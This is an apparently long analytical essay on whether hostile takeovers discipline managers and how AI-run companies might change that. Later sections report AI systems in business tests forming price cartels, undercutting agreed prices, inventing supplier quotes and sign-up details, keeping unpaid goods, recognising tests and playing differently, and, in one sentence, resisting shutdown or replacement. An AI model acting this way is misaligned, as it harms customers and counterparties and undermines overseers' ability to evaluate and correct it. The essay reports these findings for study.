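In a large study, *Do Takeover Targets Underperform?*, Agrawal and Jaffe (2003) found little sign that targets had performed poorly in either profits or share returns, even in the takeovers most likely to be disciplinary. Most of the earlier studies of share returns they reviewed had found no clear difference, but the results varied widely. In one study of 95 tender offers, the targets' shares had lagged by 55.6% over the ten years before the bid, while in another, of 85 mergers, the targets had beaten their benchmark by 12.6% over three years.

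Share returns are a poor way to detect slack, however. A company that could be worth $10 billion might be worth $7 billion for a decade because its managers waste the same proportion every year. The $7 billion price already reflects the waste, so investors who buy at that price earn a normal return. Bad management lowers returns only when it gets worse or when investors discover that it is worse than they had thought. Many of these studies could therefore have missed companies whose managers had always been bad.

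Tobin's Q should reveal lasting waste better, because years of waste keep a company's market value low relative to the cost of replacing its assets. Agrawal and Jaffe describe a study of 86 mergers in which the acquired companies had a lower Q than others of similar size or in the same industry. But a study of 371 large American companies found that hostile bidders targeted industries with a low Q, and that a company's Q relative to its industry made no significant difference to whether it was targeted.

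Morck, Shleifer and Vishny (1988), in *Alternative Mechanisms for Corporate Control*, found a similar pattern among the largest American companies. Boards tended to replace their own managers when a company did worse than its competitors. Hostile bidders concentrated on troubled industries, and the evidence that their targets lagged behind competitors was weaker. This makes sense if boards judge managers by comparing them with rivals. A board can see when its company is doing worse than others, but if every oil company is drilling too many wells, none looks worse than the rest. Hostile bids may therefore have been most useful against mistakes that a whole industry was making.

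### Whether the threat of a bid changes behaviour

Few managers face a hostile bid. In 1986, a busy year for takeovers, only 40 of the 3,336 mergers and acquisitions announced in the United States involved a contested tender offer, according to figures in *Are Hostile Takeovers Different?* by Browne and Rosengren, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. They found the targets "unremarkable", neither very bad companies nor very good ones. From 1976 to 1986, only a quarter of the companies that fought a tender offer stayed independent, and some of those had to make severe cost cuts or sell large parts of the business. A manager could therefore reasonably worry about a hostile bid even though one was unlikely.

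If that worry makes managers work harder, they should work less hard when something protects them from bids. Between 1985 and 1991, 30 American states passed business combination laws, which seemed to create a natural experiment. If a buyer acquires more than a set stake without the board's prior consent, such a law bars it from merging with the target or selling the target's assets for three to five years. Many raiders in the 1980s planned to repay their loans by selling divisions, so the laws threatened their financing.

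Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, studied the effects by comparing factories in the same state whose owners were incorporated in different states. A state's takeover law covers companies incorporated there, wherever their factories are. When Delaware passed its law in 1988, for example, a New York factory owned by a company incorporated in Delaware gained protection, while one owned by a company incorporated in California did not. Both still faced the same local economy, so any difference that opened up between such factories could be due to the law.

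After the laws passed, wages at the protected companies rose by about 1% for production workers and 4% for white-collar staff. Productivity fell, and return on capital fell by nearly 1%. The companies closed fewer old factories and opened fewer new ones, so their overall size did not change significantly. Their capital spending did not change significantly either.

These results support Manne's view and count against Marris's. If managers wanted growth and only the fear of a raider held them back, the protected companies should have expanded. Instead, their managers seem to have avoided unpleasant work, which Bertrand and Mullainathan call the "quiet life". Closing a factory causes conflict, opening one takes effort, and higher wages may help managers avoid disputes with staff.

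Competition appears to restrain this kind of slack even when bidders cannot. *Does corporate governance matter in competitive industries?* (Giroud and Mueller, 2010) found that after the laws passed, operating performance dropped significantly in industries with little competition but not in competitive ones. A company with strong rivals loses customers if its costs rise, whereas one with few rivals can let its owners bear the cost. If that is right, takeovers matter most in industries dominated by a few large companies, which are the hardest to buy.

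### Why the antitakeover laws are a weak experiment

More than 40 other papers have used state antitakeover laws to study how managers behave. Karpoff and Wittry (2018) argue in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments* that most of them misread what the laws did. One problem is that 38 states had an earlier set of very strict takeover laws until a Supreme Court decision effectively ended them in 1982. Bertrand and Mullainathan's data began in 1976, so their "before" period included years when many companies were better protected from takeover than they would be later.

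Some companies also asked for the new laws. Executives at Greyhound, the bus company, practically wrote Arizona's, and the insurer Aetna promoted Connecticut's. A company that lobbies for protection may already be in trouble, so a later fall in its profits is weak evidence of the law's effect. Many other companies already had their own takeover defences, so the laws gave them no extra protection.

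Karpoff and Wittry's 2015 draft, *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*, measured how much these problems mattered. The researchers reproduced earlier findings that the laws had affected seven things, including profitability, cash holdings and debt. Once they allowed for other laws, court decisions and companies' own defences, four of the seven effects were no longer statistically significant. Five of the seven came mainly from companies that had lobbied for the laws, and none was significant among companies with their own defences.

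Legal scholars had been sceptical for longer. As Catan and Kahan (2014) pointed out in *The Law and Finance of Anti-Takeover Statutes*, they generally think these laws add little protection, because a board can already block a bid with a poison pill. The board can adopt a pill after a bidder appears, so even a company without one has what lawyers call a shadow pill. A later reanalysis by Baker, *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much*, also found little evidence that the laws consistently affected companies.

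The most direct test is whether the laws reduced hostile bids. *Do takeover laws matter?* (Cain, McKeon and Davidoff Solomon, 2017) examined 17 takeover laws and hostile bids from 1965 to 2014. Business combination laws had no discernible effect on hostile bids, and neither did laws that confirmed a board's right to use a poison pill. Fair price laws, which make it harder to pay some shareholders less than others, reduced hostile bids. Companies with more legal protection, measured by an index of the laws, were worth less, which is consistent with the idea that managers protected from takeover waste more.

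Bertrand and Mullainathan may have found a real effect, but it is hard to attribute it to laws that did not reduce the number of bids. Managers might have felt safer than they were, and the companies that lobbied might also account for much of the effect. The evidence doesn't show that the threat of takeover does nothing, either. If boards could already stop most bids, the laws changed little, so comparing companies before and after them cannot show how managers would behave if the threat disappeared.

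Takeover defences can also help shareholders, as they did at Airgas, which later received a higher bid. In *Corporate Takeover Defenses* (2022), a review of the research, Karpoff and Wittry conclude that the defences' costs and benefits differ between companies and over a company's life, which may be why so many studies that look for one average effect disagree.

### What happens to companies that buy badly

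The British evidence suggested that managers could protect themselves by buying other companies. But according to Agrawal and Jaffe, a study in the United States, *Do Bad Bidders Make Good Targets?* (Mark Mitchell and Kenneth Lehn, 1990), found that companies were more likely to become targets themselves if investors disliked their acquisitions. The study followed 1,158 listed companies and judged investors' reaction to each acquisition by how the buyer's share price moved when it was announced.

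The British and American findings are compatible. Buying another company protects the buyer from takeover by making it larger, but overpaying lowers its share price, which attracts raiders. Agrawal and Jaffe call the evidence indirect, because one bad acquisition does not prove that a company is badly run overall. But acquisitions are the decisions that matter most when the concern is managers who seek growth.

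Raiders also dismantled many of the conglomerates that managers had built in the 1960s. Bhagat, Shleifer and Vishny (1990), in *Hostile Takeovers in the 1980s*, studied all 62 hostile contests of at least $50 million between 1984 and 1986. Fifty of the targets lost their independence. The buyers sold off about 30% of what they had acquired, mostly to companies already in the same business. After these sales, 72% of the assets that changed hands belonged to companies with similar operations.

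This is a form of discipline, but a slow one, since some of the conglomerates had lasted about twenty years. The final owner of the assets was usually another large company that wanted to expand in its own industry, rather than an owner with a special dislike of growth. Raiders often acted as brokers, much as activist funds did later. Two to three years after the takeovers, raiders, investment firms and management buyout teams controlled only 20% of the assets, and Bhagat and colleagues expected that share to shrink.

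Large cuts in investment, which Jensen's theory predicts, were uncommon and do not appear to have been an important motive for the takeovers. Layoffs explained perhaps 10% to 20% of the average premium, and tax savings usually explained somewhat less. Bhagat and colleagues thought the rest might come from running two similar businesses together, from merged competitors charging higher prices, or from buyers paying too much. Only the first would make the economy more efficient, and all three could happen even if the target's managers were good.

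A decade later the market failed to prevent much larger mistakes. *Do Shareholders of Acquiring Firms Gain from Acquisitions?* (Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz, 2003) examined 12,023 acquisitions by listed American companies from 1980 to 2001. The buyers' shareholders lost $218 billion when the deals were announced. Shareholders of small buyers gained $8 billion, while shareholders of large buyers lost $226 billion.

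In a follow-up published in 2005, the same economists found that buyers' shareholders lost $240 billion between 1998 and 2001, or 12 cents for every dollar spent, compared with $7 billion, or 1.6 cents per dollar, in all of the 1980s. The 1998 to 2001 loss exceeds the loss for the whole two decades because buyers gained in some of the earlier years. A small number of very bad deals by companies with extremely high share prices caused most of the later loss.

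Those high prices help explain why raiders did not stop them. Takeovers punish managers whose shares are cheap. A company with overpriced shares is a bad target, and it can use them to buy other companies. By the time its share price falls, the money has been spent, and a raider who replaces the managers cannot recover it. Announcement losses are only investors' first estimates, and a price may also fall because paying in shares makes investors suspect that the shares were overpriced. But even if the estimates were far off, the late 1990s would still count against the claim that takeovers restrain growth.

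### Who gains from takeovers

Shareholders who sell to a bidder gain. In 1983 Michael Jensen and Richard Ruback reviewed the early research and reported that targets' shares rose by about 30% in successful tender offers and 20% in mergers. Bidders gained about 4% in tender offers and nothing in mergers. Martin and McConnell reported that the shares of targets in their sample rose by 29.7% in the month of the announcement alone. Bhagat and colleagues reported that by the 1980s bidders in tender offers were losing small amounts on average, and took this as a sign that many managers overpaid to pursue their own goals.

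A small percentage fall in the buyer's share price can cancel out a large percentage gain for the target's shareholders, because buyers are usually much larger than their targets. When a $100 billion company pays a 30% premium for a $5 billion one, the target's shareholders gain $1.5 billion. If the buyer's shares fall by 1.5%, its shareholders lose the same amount.

The target's gain also overstates how much a bidder expects to improve the company. Malmendier, Opp and Saidi (2011), in *Cash is King*, studied bids that failed between 1980 and 2008. If the premium reflected only the bidder's plans, the targets' share prices should have returned to their pre-bid level once the bid failed. They did after offers in shares, but targets of cash offers remained 15% more valuable than before the bid, though they were not significantly more likely to receive another bid.

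The researchers think this happens because investors take a cash offer as a sign that the shares were too cheap. The bid may instead have frightened the managers into improving, as happened at Phillips and Unocal. But a failed offer paid in shares should frighten managers too, and the targets of those offers kept none of the gain. So at least part of the usual premium seems to come from investors correcting the price, which does nothing to reduce slack.

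Buyers' long-run results are harder to judge because nobody can observe how they would have done without the deal. *Winning by Losing* (Malmendier, Moretti and Peters, 2012) compared the winners and losers of close contests between two bidders, whose shares had similar returns beforehand. Over the next three years, the winners' shares did worse than the losers' by about 50% in this version of the study and by 24% in the version published in 2018. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, and it may not apply to other deals because buyers are most likely to overpay in bidding wars.

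*Why Do Corporations Merge and Why Should Law Care?*, a recent law review article, takes the most critical view. It argues that decades of research have found no lasting benefit from mergers for the companies' owners or anyone else, with exceptions that are mostly small deals between small companies. In its account, the premium only moves money from the buyer's shareholders to the target's. It attributes these mergers to agency costs, since managers of large companies are free enough from their shareholders to make acquisitions for their own reasons. The article concludes that the market for corporate control has produced "no meaningful benefits at all" and cannot be relied on to control managers.

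That conclusion about discipline is too strong. Most mergers are friendly deals not meant to punish anyone, so their average result is weak evidence about the rare bid for a badly run company, and even weaker evidence about managers who improved to avoid one. Some of the evidence is also ambiguous. The article cites studies in which buyers later resold a third or more of what they had acquired, but the raiders of the 1980s often planned to resell, and did so profitably. The article does establish that a high volume of mergers doesn't prove good management. If AI-run companies bought one another constantly, that alone would not mean that their shareholders were well protected.

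### How much discipline there is to lose

If the laws that Bertrand and Mullainathan studied did weaken the threat of takeover, their estimate suggests that this cost companies almost 1% of return on capital and lowered productivity somewhat. Losing the threat entirely could cost more, but Karpoff and Wittry's objections suggest that even the 1% estimate may be too high. The threat can be worth billions of dollars in an industry with too much cash, as the oil companies show. For most companies, though, competition and their own boards probably restrain managers more than bidders do. An economy of AI-run companies could therefore lose the threat of takeover without a disaster for shareholders, provided that those other restraints still worked.

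A company run by AI might also have less of the kind of slack that takeovers have been shown to affect. Managers' preference for a quiet life depends on human feelings about conflict and effort. Bertrand and Mullainathan note that career worries could produce similar behaviour, since a manager may avoid a new project for fear of revealing a lack of ability. An AI system might have neither problem, and might close an old factory as readily as it opened a new one. The slack that people fear from AI managers is excessive growth, and the protected companies in this study did not grow. The study therefore provides little evidence that a threat of takeover would restrain a manager whose main fault was wanting to expand.

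Overconfidence, as in Roll's hubris hypothesis, may account for some of the buyers' losses, and AI-run bidders might avoid those losses. But the announcement returns that Moeller and colleagues measured would look the same whether managers had overestimated the target or knowingly overpaid to make their own companies larger, so they do not show how much of the losses came from overconfidence.

Some of the benefit also depends on managers differing from one another. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, followed top managers as they moved between companies and found that their individual styles explained a good deal of the variation in how companies invested, borrowed and organised themselves. Replacing a manager can therefore change a company. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, describes a model in which banning mergers and acquisitions would reduce American GDP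 by about 15%, because factories could no longer pass to better-managed companies. That benefit is much larger than any found in studies of discipline, but it is simulated and would disappear if every company used the same AI manager.

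## Whether AI-run bidders would want anything different from the managers they replace

A takeover helps a company's owners only if the new manager differs from the old one in a way the owners would want. AI systems have run only very small businesses so far. Those businesses, some simulations and a study of human managers' decisions give an early idea of what AI-run bidders would aim for and whether they would compete with one another.

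### Skyfall's three acquisitions

By November 2026 Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up, had bought three small digital businesses and put an AI system called Steve in charge of them. One had raised its monthly revenue by 127.7%, another was taking 3% less than when Skyfall bought it, and the third was too new to assess, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*. The second business had been losing revenue for five years, so a 3% drop may be better than its previous owner could have expected.

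A human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions. In its announcement, Skyfall AI described rules that check each action before Steve takes it. The rules can let Steve go ahead, let it go ahead and notify the owner, make it wait for approval, or forbid the action. For example, an owner might let Steve refund customers up to $30 without asking. Since a person still makes some strategic decisions, these businesses are only partly AI-run.

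The announcement measured success by revenue and gave no profit figures. Suppose a business that takes $10,000 a month grows to $22,770 because its AI manager spends an extra $15,000 a month on advertising. Revenue rises by 127.7%, but the owner is $2,230 a month worse off. Nothing suggests that Skyfall's business grew this way, but its revenue figures don't rule it out. Some of the growth may also have come before Steve took over, because the growth figure covers a full quarter and Skyfall said only that Steve had run the business for more than two months.

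Baumol thought human managers pursued sales at their shareholders' expense. At Skyfall, people chose revenue as the goal. In July the company planned to buy a small business for up to $1 million and double that business's revenue within six months, and in November it set aside another $2 million to buy five more start-ups. This may be sensible, since young software companies often put revenue first and earn profits later. But if Steve learns to do whatever raises revenue, it will seek growth because its owners made it do so.

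These purchases provide little evidence on whether takeovers discipline managers. Skyfall looked for companies that their owners ran themselves or with a handful of staff, and an owner who manages the business already bears the cost of any waste. Another buyer, Rocketable, is looking for businesses that already do well. It wants software products that earn $250,000 to $600,000 a year in profit and plans to run them with AI agents instead of employees, according to its page at the start-up investor Y Combinator.

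### What AI managers have done with real money

Andon Labs tests AI systems by letting them run businesses, starting with a vending machine at the offices of the AI developer Anthropic. A year later, co-founder Lukas Petersson doubted that humans could do much better, according to *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He also said that the AI performed better in simpler businesses.

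Andon's café in Stockholm supports that. Its AI manager, Mona, had a budget of $21,000 and instructions to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the details itself. Within about a month of opening in April 2026, it had spent over $16,000 and sold $5,700 worth of food and drink, according to Landymore (2026), *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. It had bought 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. By November the café was still unprofitable. On most days it made fewer than ten sales, and on many days Mona cost at least as much to run as the café took in, according to Tuutti (2026), *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*. Andon's shop in San Francisco was also losing money, according to the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

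Mona wasted a lot of money by repeatedly reordering supplies, not by trying to build an empire. An Andon employee thought this happened because Mona could hold only a limited amount of text in memory and forgot its earlier orders. A bidder with a better system could fix that.

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, shows more about aims. In this test, AI systems think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, three systems each ran five businesses for 77 hours, with $1,000 of real money per business. All 15 businesses lost money. Losses ranged from $18 to $503, with the largest at a business that printed funeral programmes.

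| AI system | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Which system did best depends on the measure. Fable would have won if Andon had judged by revenue, as Skyfall did. But its five businesses lost a total of $1,013, spending about $2.45 for every dollar they took in, not counting the cost of computing. Astra lost the least money because it did very little. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, and it read a rule about delivery within 24 hours so strictly that it turned paying customers away. An owner who judged by revenue would have replaced Astra with Fable and lost more than twice as much money.

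New businesses often lose money at first, and Fable's advertising might eventually have paid off. Still, Astra's caution looks more like the quiet life that Bertrand and Mullainathan described than like a desire for growth, so AI managers do not all expand regardless of losses.

AI-run bidders may pursue growth at a loss if somebody tells them to grow. In Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, an AI agent got a working phone app, $350 and the instruction "Grow this business as much as possible, now." Bottleneck did not specify how much that growth was worth. After 24 hours the app had gone from 61 users to 66 and earned no new revenue. Bottleneck put the total loss at $447, or about $89 for each new user.

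### What a machine learns from human managers

An AI manager might also expand too much without being told to grow, because it learned from people who did. *AI in Corporate Governance* (Nikolov, Schuerhoff and Wagner, 2025) examines whether a machine can work out what a company is for by studying its decisions. The researchers trained a machine on a large set of companies' investment and financing choices, and it learned from the managers to underestimate the "shadow cost of capital", roughly what shareholders give up when a company ties up their money, including the better uses it might have had.

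Suppose shareholders could earn 10% elsewhere at similar risk, and a factory that costs $100 million will earn $9 million a year indefinitely. The factory is worth $90 million to the shareholders, so building it loses them $10 million. A manager who thinks capital costs 8% values the factory at $112.5 million and builds it. The same manager will approve every project that returns between 8% and 10%, and the company will grow past the size best for its owners.

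This AI manager could copy the choices of Mueller's managers, who accepted low returns because they liked growth, without sharing their motive. An AI-run bidder with this habit would overvalue companies as well as factories. It could pay too much for a target, believe it had found a bargain, and honestly report that belief to its shareholders.

The bias remained after the researchers allowed for difficulty raising money, having few physical assets, psychological biases, and social and environmental goals. They might still have left out something that managers were right to consider, in which case some of the apparent bias would be good judgement. The study shows that a machine trained on managers' decisions can learn their bias, but not that Claude or GPT has done so. The researchers trained their own machine, and language models are trained on finance textbooks as well as records of what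 managers did.

Some growth would be good for shareholders. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that many of the usual limits on a company's size come from people, who pass on information slowly and mostly dislike work. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and a company can copy an improvement in one agent to all the others. The best size for an AI-run company may therefore be larger than for a human-run one. If an AI-run bidder bought many companies, it might be wasting its shareholders' money or moving towards that size, and shareholders could not tell which from the number of purchases alone.

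### When every bidder makes the same mistake

If AI managers learn from the same records, the incumbent and its rivals may share a fault, in which case no rival gains by bidding to correct it.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice exams to measure how alike language models' mistakes are. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With three wrong answers to choose from, they would have agreed a third of the time by chance. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different developers had built them. Some of this agreement may come from questions with one very tempting wrong answer, which would also mislead people who think independently. The models are also well out of date, and choosing an exam answer is very different from deciding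 whether to close a factory.

Even a 60% overlap would leave takeovers useful, because only one bidder has to notice the incumbent's mistake. Suppose the incumbent is overexpanding and each of five potential bidders has a 60% chance of sharing the error. If those chances are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one bidder will see the error. If all five use the same system, the chance falls to 40%. If the error comes from something in every system's training, such as managers' low estimate of the cost of capital, the chance may be close to zero. Shareholders therefore benefit much less from having many bidders than from having bidders with different systems.

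Competing systems can also be weak at the same task. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an AI system gets $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices, and handle late deliveries and refund demands. By late September 2026, the best systems were GPT-6 Astra, which ended with $15,515 on average, and GPT-6 Sol, with $14,428. A strong human strategy could make about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

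If GPT-6 Sol ran your vending machine, you would earn about $48,600 a year less than with that strategy. But the best AI-run bidder, Astra, could add only $1,087, and it costs $706 a year more than Sol in fees. Hardly any bid would be worth making, however much room for improvement remained. A skilled human bidder could do far better, if there were still any. The systems may fall short for different reasons, so these results don't prove that they make the same mistakes. Their scores have also been rising fast, and better systems would improve incumbents as well as bidders.

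There is also evidence that AI systems differ from one another. Given the same task and money, Astra hardly traded, Fable advertised heavily, and Neon invented birth dates on two sign-up forms, which Fable refused to do. If such differences carried over to large companies, replacing one developer's system with another's would change how the company behaved, though shareholders might not like the change.

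### Whether AI bidders would compete

Even bidders that see different opportunities would not discipline managers if they agreed not to bid for one another's companies. Most research on collusion by machines concerns prices. Hadfield and Koh review studies in which independent pricing programs kept prices above the competitive level, in experiments and in real markets. In a 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues, programs that could not communicate learned to respond to a rival's price cut by cutting their own prices for a while, then gradually raising them again. This is tacit collusion, in which competitors keep prices high without discussing it.

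One explanation is that these programs experiment too little. If low prices do badly early on, a program may stop trying them before it discovers that undercutting rivals would be profitable. If that is right, the high prices come partly from poor learning, and a more capable system might compete harder, though it might also better understand what it could gain by keeping prices high.

Systems built on language models can talk to each other. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes eight-round auctions in which every participant was a language model that could message the others. All the models tested used the messages to form cartels, agreeing on minimum prices and enforcing them, though their instructions had not suggested it. This was explicit collusion, and most of it would be illegal between real companies. A regulator who could read the messages could prove it much more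 easily than tacit collusion.

Andon's tests show how easily such agreements form and break. In its arena, several AI systems run vending machines at the same location for a simulated year, and each is scored only on its own earnings. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that the competitors in July 2026 were Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, which could email one another under pseudonyms. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it immediately cut its own price to $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent profit per bottle to become the cheapest seller (Reece, 2026).

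Some systems form cartels much more readily than others. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 formed them in 9 of 12 runs of another set of simulations. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined them in all six of its arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. Willingness to collude can therefore change a lot from one version to the next, and a developer may be able to train it away. Opus 5.5 also ended the solo test with about $1,900 less than Opus 5. It had no competitors there to collude with, so honesty about prices does not explain the difference, but an owner who looked only at the bank balance would have preferred Opus 5.

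These are a few games with imaginary customers, and the systems may not have taken them seriously. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), describes how Fable 5.2 realised that it was taking Andon's test and remembered details from the paper about it. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap, placed only small orders and finished twelfth. A system may collude more than it would in business if it believes nobody is really paying the higher prices, and less if it believes its developer is watching.

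Collusion in takeovers could take two forms, with opposite effects on managers. In one, bidders agree not to compete with each other. Suppose a company is worth 80 under its current manager, one bidder could make it worth 90, and another could make it worth 87. If they compete, the better bidder has to pay slightly over 87. If the weaker bidder agrees to stay away, the better one might win at 82, if shareholders will sell at that price. The target's owners receive about 5 less, but the manager still loses the job. Such a deal also makes bidding more profitable, so managers have more to fear.

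A pact among companies never to bid for one another would be worse. Every incumbent manager would be safe, and shareholders would never see the bids that might have been made. Such a pact would probably be harder to maintain than a cartel in drinks, because a company that broke it could gain billions of dollars at once, and its target, once acquired, could not retaliate. But bids are public, so the remaining members would find out immediately and could retaliate against the bidder.

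AI managers might find it easier to agree not to take over each other's companies if they came from the same developer. Hadfield and Koh note that AI agents may be able to read each other's code, which would let each check what the other was going to do. They also suggest that a developer could engage in "backdoor collusion" by selling agents that are good at keeping prices high together. If one developer supplied the managers of most large companies, it might find that boards liked a system that never tried to take over its other customers.

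### How a worse manager can outbid a better one

Bidders that compete fiercely can still harm shareholders, because the winner may want control for reasons of its own. Economists use the term "private benefits of control" for what a controller gains from running a company and does not share with the other shareholders, such as status, a chance to direct business to friends and the pleasure of running something large. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart's 1988 paper, *One Share-One Vote and the Market for Corporate Control*, studied how these benefits affect contests for control. A bidder who would run a company worse than the incumbent can win if it values control enough.

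Suppose a company is worth 80 under its current managers. A growth-seeking bidder would make it worth only 75, but offers 82 from its own company's funds. The target's owners accept and gain 2. The bidder's owners lose 7, because they paid 82 for something worth 75. Someone who owns the same fraction of both companies bears that fraction of the combined loss of 5. An investor gains only if their fraction of the target is more than three and a half times their fraction of the bidder. Most people who save through broad index funds own similar fractions of both.

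An entrepreneur who paid the 82 personally would make this bid only if they valued control at more than 7. A manager who owns 1% of the bidder and is spending the company's money loses only 0.07, so any private benefit above that makes the bid attractive. An AI manager that owns no shares bears none of the loss, so even a slight preference for size could lead it to overpay, unless it also aimed to protect the shareholders' money.

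As in Mueller's example, a better bidder might still lose the auction. A bidder that could raise the company's value to 85 should stop at 85, while the growth-seeking bidder can bid 86 because it is spending other people's money. Unlike Roll's overconfident managers, the growth-seeking bidder knows it is overpaying.

An AI system that runs a bidder has no salary, friends or social standing, but it can still choose as if it had private benefits to gain. If it was trained to treat expansion as success, it will sacrifice some of the shareholders' money to expand, much as a vain chief executive would. The system's developer may also benefit, by earning licence fees from every company that the bidder takes over and installs it in. Hadfield and Koh add that AI agents produce data as they work, and that developers can use this data to improve them. A developer could therefore gain from an acquisition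 that lost money for the bidder's owners.

### Whether owners could choose better aims

The best reply to all this is that owners can set an AI manager's aims more directly than a human manager's. A board that hires a person has to accept that person's ambitions and try to offset them with shares and bonuses. Hadfield and Koh observe that designers can, in theory, choose an AI agent's preferences freely, and can try to give it no wish to shirk. A board could tell its system to use a 10% cost of capital, count every share it issues as a cost and buy a company only if the purchase raises the value of each existing share. Nikolov and colleagues propose a way to measure how far decisions depart from shareholder value and to correct them.

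Current AI systems respond strongly to the goal they are given. The instructions for Vending-Bench 2 tell the AI to "maximize profits and your bank account balance", and some systems go further in pursuing that goal than most owners would like. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. These systems were trying to make money for the owner, so they are poor examples of a manager that takes from its shareholders. But a real company would have to answer for such conduct in court, and a bidder that invents supplier quotes might also invent a competing offer.

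An AI system may learn a different goal from the one its owners wrote down. Hadfield and Koh compare an AI's goals to a contract that cannot cover every situation. Designers reward the behaviour they can think of, and when AI systems face something new, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". In some tests, AI systems have also resisted being shut down or replaced, so owners may find it harder to change a goal than to set one.

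Letting owners choose their AI systems' aims could also prevent good deals. Owners often do better in a negotiation if their agent is not too eager to agree. Suppose a takeover would raise a company's value from 80 to 85. The bidder's owners build a system that insists on keeping at least 4 of the gain, and the target's owners do the same. There is only 5 to share, so the systems cannot agree, and a takeover that could have helped both sides fails. Human negotiators can be stubborn too, but it is harder to make a person stubborn on purpose and prove it to the other side.

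The owners of a vending machine can write the AI's instructions themselves, but a large company has thousands of shareholders, so its board would write them, or executives and suppliers whom the board trusted. A board that wanted to run a larger company could give its system the same order that Bottleneck gave, and the system would follow it while wasting the shareholders' money. Replacing the system would not help unless the instructions changed too.

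Owners can test an AI manager's judgement thousands of times before giving it any money, which they could never do with a human manager. They could show it old acquisitions, with only the information available at the time, and see how often it would have bought and at what price. A system that kept choosing to overpay would reveal its bias, regardless of its instructions. But it may recognise the test. Fable 5.2 remembered a paper about vending machines, and a system trained on the financial press will remember which famous mergers failed. Owners would need to disguise the companies or use deals that nobody had written about.

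## Whether share prices would still show which management serves owners

Few shareholders would run such tests themselves. Most would rely on Manne's premise that the share price falls when managers fail shareholders. AI could undermine that premise in two ways. Prices might stop reflecting how well managers run a company, or they might reflect its profits accurately while the company left its shareholders worse off in other ways.

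### How prices guide bidders

*The Real Effects of Financial Markets* (Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang, 2011) tested whether low share prices attract bidders. It estimated what American companies could be worth from the prices of successful companies with similar characteristics, then measured how far each company's price fell below that estimate. A company at the 75th percentile of this discount was only one percentage point more likely to receive a bid in the following year than a company at the 25th.

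But prices also respond to expected bids. Investors pay more for a company they think somebody will buy, so the most likely targets may not look cheap. The researchers therefore needed price falls unrelated to the company. When savers withdraw money from a mutual fund, the fund has to sell shares, which can depress their prices for up to two years. Savers who leave a general fund are not usually thinking about whether one of its companies will be taken over. When withdrawals widened the discount by the same amount as before, the chance of a bid rose by seven percentage points, from an average of about 6% a year.

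This is good evidence that bidders respond to prices. It may also help explain why Agrawal and Jaffe found that targets had performed much like other companies, since investors who expected a bid would already have pushed up their share prices.

The result also shows a weakness in takeovers as a form of discipline, because the managers of these companies had done nothing to make the price fall. If AI traders made prices less accurate, bidders would still find bargains, but more of them would be well-run companies that the market had mistakenly underpriced. Managers would then have less to gain from running a company well.

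Expecting a bid can raise the share price enough to prevent it. Suppose shares are worth $60 under bad managers and $90 under a bidder, and shareholders insist on 40% above the market price. At $60, the bidder pays $84 and makes $6 a share. But if investors give the bid an even chance, they will pay $72, and the bidder would then have to offer about $101 for shares worth $90. If the bidder gives up, the price falls back to $60 and a bid makes sense again. The price can settle at about $64, where a bidder just breaks even. At that price, investors see only a one-in-seven chance of a bid, although the managers are wasting a third of what the company could be worth.

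Edmans and colleagues point out that a chief executive can discourage a takeover by expressing concern about one in public. They also quote a 2005 newspaper report that hopes of takeovers had made small American banks harder to buy. AI traders that were better at predicting bids might make this problem worse, because they would raise the price before the bidder had bought many shares.

The same three economists describe a related problem in *Feedback Effects, Asymmetric Trading, and the Limits to Arbitrage*. A trader who discovers that a company is making a mistake can profit by selling its shares before the price falls. But if the sales alert the managers and they correct the mistake, the price may recover and the trader may lose money. Traders therefore sell less, and prices reflect bad news more slowly than good news.

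### When AI traders learn to hold back

Investors would also have to interpret reports written by the AI manager. The manager could test thousands of drafts on the systems that analysts used and publish the one they rated most highly. It might do this to hide slack, or with no aim to deceive, because its board rewarded it for a high share price. Auditors could check last year's figures more easily than a claim that a new factory would pay for itself. This risk is conjecture, whereas economists have studied AI trading in simulated markets.

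*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) models a market in which a few traders know what an asset is worth. Other traders buy and sell at random, and a third group responds to the price but not to news about the asset. A market maker sees the orders and sets the price. The informed traders profit by buying when the asset is worth more than its price, but large orders reveal what they know and move the price against them. If they all order less, they earn more in total, and the price reflects less of their knowledge.

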